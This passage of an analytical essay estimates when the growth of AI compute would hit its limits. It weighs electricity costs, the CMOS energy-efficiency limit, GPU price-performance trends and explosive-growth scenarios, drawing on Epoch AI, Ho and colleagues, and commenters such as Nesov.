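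The fast paths also assume that someone keeps paying, and in anything like the present economy, money would limit AI long before energy did. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Ho and colleagues use for American industry, 1% of the Earth's energy would cost about $1,400 trillion a year, more than ten times the output of the world economy, before buying any chips. Electricity might become much cheaper, but even at a cent per kilowatt-hour the bill would exceed today's world output. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on electricity for AI at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would get 10,000 terawatt-hours, about a third of the electricity it consumes today.

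### The transistor limit is closer

The physical limit on CMOS efficiency is only 2.3 orders of magnitude away, and chips approach it even if total spending stays flat. The table gives the year in which chips would reach the limit at each of three measured rates of improvement, starting from the H100 in 2023.

| Efficiency doubles every | Low limit (40-fold) | Central limit (207-fold) | High limit (1,000-fold) |
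|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 years | 2037 | 2044 | 2050 |
| 2.1 years | 2034 | 2039 | 2044 |
| 1.6 years | 2031 | 2035 | 2039 |

The slowest rate, which Ho and colleagues cite, is for 32-bit operations. The middle rate, 40% a year, comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The fastest follows from a finding by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years while power use doubled only every 15 years.

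Recent chips fit the slowest rate best. Counting its share of cooling and other equipment, an H100 does about 5.8×10¹¹ 16-bit operations per joule. The Rubin site, about four years later, does 2.7 times as many, which is a doubling every 2.7 years. Efficiency has risen faster for 4-bit numbers, which Rubin handles directly and the H100 does not, but chipmakers can add 4-bit support only once.

If AI capital spending kept growing by 70% a year, it would pass 5% of world output in 2030 and 10% in 2031. Central estimates for the CMOS limit range from 2035 to 2044, so the economic ceiling probably comes first, by roughly five to fifteen years. If slower growth delayed the economic ceiling until the late 2030s, the two limits could arrive together.

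### When efficiency stops improving

The CMOS limit matters most once spending levels off, because cheaper computing is then the only source of exponential growth. Ho and colleagues point out that, as long as power is expensive, the efficiency limit also caps how much computing a fixed budget can buy, however cheap chips become.

By their figures, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free but no more efficient, a dollar would buy 11 times as much computing, because only the electricity bill would remain. If they also became 207 times as efficient, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much. At 1.4-fold growth a year, computing per dollar would reach that cap in 23 years, around 2046. With efficiency one standard deviation lower or higher, it would take 18 or 28 years. Halving the price of electricity would add two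 years.

A limit on energy efficiency would slow progress in price-performance gradually. Suppose chip prices per operation and energy use per operation both fall 1.4-fold a year, and efficiency stops improving in 2039. Electricity would still be about a tenth of the total cost, so cheaper chips would keep lowering that cost for several years. By about 2046 electricity would be half of it, and price-performance would improve half as fast, then more and more slowly. If spending were flat, the physical limit would turn a mild slowdown into a severe one, with compute going from slow exponential growth to linear growth, and then to a plateau once chips were retired as fast as they were bought.

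This calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes chips keep getting cheaper after transistors stop improving. It is pessimistic in another, because Ho and colleagues define CMOS narrowly, so their limit excludes optical connections, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory. Their limit is more than four orders of magnitude away from Landauer's bound, which would leave a replacement technology plenty of room to improve. But someone would have to pay to develop it and build the factories when spending was no longer growing.

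Such limits can take effect without ending progress. Epoch AI's earlier forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, fitted a model to 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and assumed that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres. It predicted that performance on 32-bit numbers would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Rubin already reaches 1.3×10¹⁴. The forecast may well prove right, but it excludes the specialised circuits that do most AI arithmetic. With those, Rubin performs 3.5×10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers.

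### How long chips can keep getting cheaper

The rate of 1.4 times a year is itself an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 processors released between 2006 and 2021. Computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years across all of them (1.32-fold growth a year), every 2.07 years for those that AI researchers typically used (1.40-fold), and every 2.95 years for the fastest (1.26-fold). Ten orders of magnitude would take 68 years at the 1.40-fold rate and 98 years at the 1.26-fold rate.

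Newer data support a similar rate, for different reasons. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that release prices doubled about every five years. Given the growth in 16-bit performance, this means performance per dollar rose roughly 1.4-fold each year. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100 from 2016 with its GB300 from 2025 and finds 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price, or 37 times the performance per dollar. That is 1.49-fold a year, the same as its estimate for all AI chips sold since 2023.

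Part of this growth can't continue. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular account of Nvidia's progress, because it compares older chips working on 16-bit numbers with newer ones working on 4-bit numbers, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Developers have gone from 16 bits to 8 to 4, and only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. Memory also limits performance. Its bandwidth, the speed at which it can supply a chip with data, has doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so chips increasingly have to wait for data, and peak speeds overstate the performance buyers get.

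Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that transistor density is still growing exponentially on the best chips, but that it stagnated more than a decade ago at the best available price. Hennessy (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the time between generations of chip manufacturing is also increasing.

One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* still expected 1.4-fold annual growth to last until 2045. Performance per area of silicon had recently grown about 1.35-fold a year, which he attributed mostly to denser transistors (1.25-fold) and the rest to chip design (1.1-fold). He expected this growth to slow to 1.25-fold a year, but thought the amount of silicon buyers get per dollar would grow about 1.1-fold a year. He attributed about half of the growth in silicon per dollar to cheaper manufacturing and the rest to a one-time fourfold drop in chip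 prices, which he expected as Nvidia's profit margin shrank.

Nesov replied that the margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, so removing it would raise computing per dollar by a third, not fourfold. Spread over twenty years, this correction lowers the reader's forecast from about 1.4-fold to 1.33-fold growth a year. At the slower rate, a 1,000-fold gain takes 24 years instead of 21.

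### Whether flat spending would slow chip research

Flat spending could also slow these gains, since chip sales pay for chip research. A commenter who raised this objection to Nesov's calculation thought improvement would drop to nearly zero, because better chips require exponentially growing research budgets. Chip progress would then depend on growth in spending, much as algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute in the models where compute drives better methods.

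The idea-production law gives a less drastic answer. Suppose research spending becomes constant just when price-performance, P, is improving at a continuous rate g. Then

*P = (1 + β · g · t)^(1/β)*

where β again measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The table is an illustration that starts from 1.4-fold growth a year. The true value of β for AI chips is uncertain.

| Research spending and β | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years |
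|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing, 1.4-fold gains continue | 29-fold | 840-fold |
| Constant, β = 0.2 | 13-fold | 71-fold |
| Constant, β = 0.5 | 7-fold | 19-fold |
| Constant, β = 1 | 4-fold | 8-fold |

With β at 0.5, annual improvement in price-performance falls from 40% to 13% after ten years. Price-performance keeps rising, but as a power of time instead of exponentially. Flat spending would then end exponential growth in compute even without a physical limit.

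Nesov disputed the timing more than the logic, replying that this decade's spending has yet to produce its gains and that the 2030s might be fine. Another reader expected unusually large gains before 2030 for the same reason. The commenter allowed that phones and other products might pay for enough transistor research to keep it growing. Nesov also distrusts forecasts built from individual causes, because price-performance has kept improving as one source of gains replaced another. For instance, advanced packaging may now be lowering the cost of everything in a data centre other than the chips.

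Nesov's point about delays is convincing for the early 2030s. It is weaker for the 2040s, when chipmakers would have had flat budgets for a decade and would be working close to the limits of CMOS. Several calculations of the coming slowdown assume a constant rate of 1.4-fold a year until 2050, which is therefore more likely to be too high than too low in the later years.

### If the economy grows much faster

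Which limit comes first could change if AI enlarged the economy enough to raise the ceiling on spending. *The industrial explosion* describes how this might start. AI would first direct human workers, making them nearly as productive as today's best, which would enlarge the physical economy by a moderate factor. Once people could not work any more efficiently, demand for physical labour would drive the development of robots. Forethought adds a feedback loop in which AI and robots build more computer chips.

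The economy would have to grow enough to cover the $1,400 trillion electricity bill before the Earth's energy became the limit. The table shows how long it would take for spending on AI to reach that amount, if electricity stayed at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and AI spending were a fixed share of world output.

| Growth of world output | AI receives 1% of output | AI receives 10% of output |
|---|---|---|
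| 3% a year | 245 years | 167 years |
| 30% a year | 28 years | 19 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years | 7 years |

At ordinary growth rates, the energy limit won't matter to anyone now alive. With explosive growth of 30% a year, the economy would reach the limit around the middle of the century. It could reach it in the 2030s only if the whole economy doubled every year or so, and the number of power stations would have to grow just as fast.

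Chips would reach the CMOS limit before that. If automated research doubled the usual pace of efficiency gains, a chip would become 207 times as efficient in about eight years instead of sixteen. Further growth would then require more chips and electricity, or a new kind of chip, which the automated researchers might well develop.

In this scenario, the exact position of a limit would barely affect when compute reached it, but it would determine how much compute the world ended up with. Forethought estimates that better chips and Earth-based energy together allow about 11 more orders of magnitude of compute, and that capturing all of the sun's output would add another nine. Those nine would take a further 30 years even if compute doubled every year.
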